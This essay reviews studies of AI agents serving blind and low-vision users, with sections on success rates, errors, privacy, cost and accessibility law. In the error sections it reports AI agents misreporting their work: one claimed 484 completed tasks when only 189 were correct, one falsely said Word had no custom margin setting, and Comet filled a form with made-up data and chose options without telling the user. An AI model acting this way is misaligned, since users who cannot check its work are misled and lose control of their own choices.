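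Agents can also save time. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The researchers then compared the agent with a screen reader alone in follow-up interviews about some of the participants' tasks. Participants completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and averaged 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result on Windows in *A11y-CUA Dataset*. They asked eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people to do 60 everyday tasks, such as making a chart or moving a file, then gave the same tasks to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

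| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with a mouse, a keyboard and the normal screen | 78% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with only a keyboard, while a screen reader ran | 42% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with the screen magnified to 150% | 28% | 1,072 seconds |

Blind and low-vision people were faster than the agent and completed slightly more tasks. This result probably differs from Peng and colleagues' partly because Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had checked that a person could do every task with a keyboard. Peng and colleagues let participants choose what to automate, and participants presumably chose tasks they found tedious or difficult. Agents may help most when an interface is very hard to use.

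Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments. In the OS-Omni tests, some recent models beat people on Linux. Low success rates are therefore a weaker argument against agents than they were a year ago.

### Agents under screen-reader and magnifier conditions

The last two rows of the table are easy to misread. The test mainly shows how much worse the agent became without a mouse, because the agent still received the full screen as an image and could not use the screen reader's speech. An agent also doesn't have to use a screen reader to help someone who does, so a score of 42% does not mean that it would fail a blind person on 58% of tasks.

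When an agent and a person share a task, a sighted person can watch the pointer move and take over at any time. A blind person needs to know which window and control have the focus, and the agent often lost track of this after a dialog box opened. When the screen was magnified, the control the agent needed was often just outside the visible area.

The agents also tended to complete every step except the last, such as pressing "Save". The blind participants were more careful, waiting for the screen reader to finish speaking and often repeating an action to confirm that it had worked. This made them slower but helped them avoid mistakes.

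### Mistakes and choices the user does not notice

In Peng and colleagues' field study, the agent reported completing 484 tasks but completed only 189 of them correctly. Of the other 295, 113 were plain failures, such as adding an item to the basket as the cheapest without sorting the products by price. In the remaining 182, the user had left a choice open and the agent made it without asking.

One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the rest. Based on the interviews, participants seemed never to realise they had a choice in 95% of such cases, though the sample was only four people. A sighted shopper would probably have seen the other bottles on the page.

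Other studies describe similar problems:

- Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, observed a computer engineer with low vision using Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. Comet put made-up information into a form on a public administration website without asking him. On a shopping website, it chose a product option for him without telling him it existed. He still liked how fluid the conversation was and remained optimistic about such browsers.
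- In the three-week study by Kodandaram and colleagues, the agent failed to find Word's custom margin settings and reported that Word had no such option. Someone who didn't know Word well might have believed it.

*More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, helps explain why these errors are hard to catch. Its blind and low-vision participants generally could not check an AI's description for themselves. Checking was easiest when they already knew something about the subject, so they were least able to catch errors when they most needed help.

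An accessible page lets users check an agent's work themselves. Suppose an agent reports that it has paid a blind customer's £84 electricity bill. If the receipt page works with a screen reader, the customer can read the amount and date without the agent. Otherwise, the customer has to trust the agent or ask another AI or a sighted person. Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but people would still need a way to find the rest.

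### Agents that stop and ask

Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae to deal with unnoticed choices. At each step, Morae checks whether the user's request leaves something undecided. If so, it pauses and presents the options as a form that works with a screen reader. It also plays sounds when it clicks or types.

Ten blind and low-vision people compared Morae with Operator and a simpler agent. They completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the simpler agent. All ten preferred Morae, although it took 129 seconds per task and Operator took 87. They spent much of the extra time making choices that the other agents had made for them.

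In a separate technical test, Morae paused at the right step in about 70% of the tasks that required a pause. But about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or mistimed, and it did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause. One participant wanted to set how often the agent interrupted, which seems sensible, since someone might want to approve every payment but not every scroll.

*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) tests whether agents can explain each step and stop when they should. In one task, the agent must fill in payment details and return control to the user before pressing the final button. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the three models tested, succeeded in 44% of 25 tasks. The models received no screenshots, and the test accepts only one route through each task, so the score may underestimate what agents can do.

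Participants in several studies wanted help without giving up control. One told Kodandaram and colleagues, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Others wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar menu or teach them the steps so they could do the task themselves next time. AskEase, the assistant described in *From Struggle to Success* (2026), guides screen reader users through a task instead of doing it for them. Such guidance is useful only if the app works with a screen reader.

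The screen-reader agents that Ramineni and colleagues proposed in August 2026 would also depend on the accessible design that agents are supposed to replace. These agents would use a standard accessibility tree to move the focus, press controls, search the screen and read text aloud by the word, sentence or block. The researchers acknowledge that missing labels would remain a problem. A stored profile would record each user's needs, such as larger controls or a confirmation before the agent deletes anything. People wouldn't have to explain their needs again on every device, but someone would have to protect the resulting record of their disabilities.

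All of these studies focused on people with visual impairments. Peng and colleagues mention people with motor impairments only as a group to study in future work. A sighted person who cannot use a mouse may easily see that an agent has chosen the wrong product but struggle to stop it in time. Results from blind users are therefore not enough to judge how well agents would serve this person.

### Privacy, cost and dependence

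Some blind participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. An inaccessible page can do a lot of harm in these tasks, so an agent that people don't trust with them is a poor replacement for accessible pages.

The agent's own interface can make the privacy problem worse. ChatGPT agent lets users take over its browser to type a password or prove they are human. In the forum discussion Stephen started, a Windows user reported that the screen readers JAWS and NVDA could not read this browser at all. A blind user might therefore have to type a password into the chat, which a sighted user could avoid. One person did type a password there, and another planned to change any password immediately after sharing it. These reports come from the product's first weeks, and OpenAI may have since fixed the fault.

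Blind people who cannot use a website often have to ask a relative or a stranger for help, which isn't private either. Some might rather show their bank statement to a company's software than to a neighbour. That is a good reason to offer agents, but customers who can use the bank's own page don't have to choose between the two.

Agents also shift the cost of access from the company to its disabled customers. Forum members paid $20 a month for ChatGPT agent, and one reported a limit of 40 requests a month. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues spent about $3,060 on 180 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $17 per attempt. Other agents cost much less, and prices may fall, but customers can use the screen reader NVDA for free.

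A subscription doesn't guarantee access either. One forum member's agent disconnected and would not reconnect that morning, and others found that the same agent would not open Amazon. App companies can also block agents, as the Doubao dispute showed, and a company that does so can hardly rely on them to serve its disabled customers.

### Whether companies would stop maintaining accessible pages

Companies' enthusiasm for cheap overlays suggests that some would welcome a reason to spend less on accessibility. In *6 Agents on Friday. 47 by Monday*, a message to a National Federation of the Blind mailing list, Littlefield (2026) supports using AI but complains that executives who have never used a screen reader are trying to replace accessibility staff with it. This is one worker's account and doesn't show how common the practice is.

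AI could instead help companies repair their pages, but developers may trust it too much. Deque's *For your business to thrive in the agentic AI era* reports that 88% of 200 surveyed engineering leaders whose teams use AI to write code trusted that the code was accessible. In a separate benchmark that Deque cites, 35 of 37 leading models produced several serious accessibility faults by default. Deque sells accessibility services, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

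Peng and colleagues, who built an agent to get around inaccessible pages, still urge developers to make pages accessible and easy to use. This is the safer course, because a page that works with a screen reader also serves people who can't afford an agent or don't want one.

### What disability organisations and the law ask for

American blindness organisations see benefits in AI but still want accessible websites and apps. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* says that AI can make information accessible and support independence, but can also make mistakes, endanger privacy or be inaccessible itself. In its principles for AI, the foundation asks for educational technology to be fully accessible whether or not it uses AI.

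The American Council of the Blind wants clear, enforceable standards requiring websites and apps to be accessible. In May 2026 the National Federation of the Blind sued the US government for delaying web accessibility rules, according to Access Information News (2026). None of these positions treats an agent as a replacement for an accessible page. But they come from blindness organisations, and groups representing people with other disabilities may have different priorities.

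The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI agents to online services. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, wants developers to build accessibility into the protocol before new visual interfaces repeat the barriers of earlier ones.

US law leaves limited room for substitutes. The Justice Department's 2024 rule on state and local government websites and apps allows a separate accessible version only where technical or legal limitations prevent the government body from making the original accessible. It also permits alternative methods that provide substantially equivalent or greater accessibility and usability. An agent that completes about half of a blind person's commands would be hard to defend as substantially equivalent. A much better agent might qualify for some tasks, but the government would have to consider whether disabled people could use it as privately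 and cheaply as others use the website.

In the EU, the European Accessibility Act requires a bank to fix an unlabelled "Pay" button even if a customer has bought an AI agent to get past it, unless one of the law's exceptions applies.
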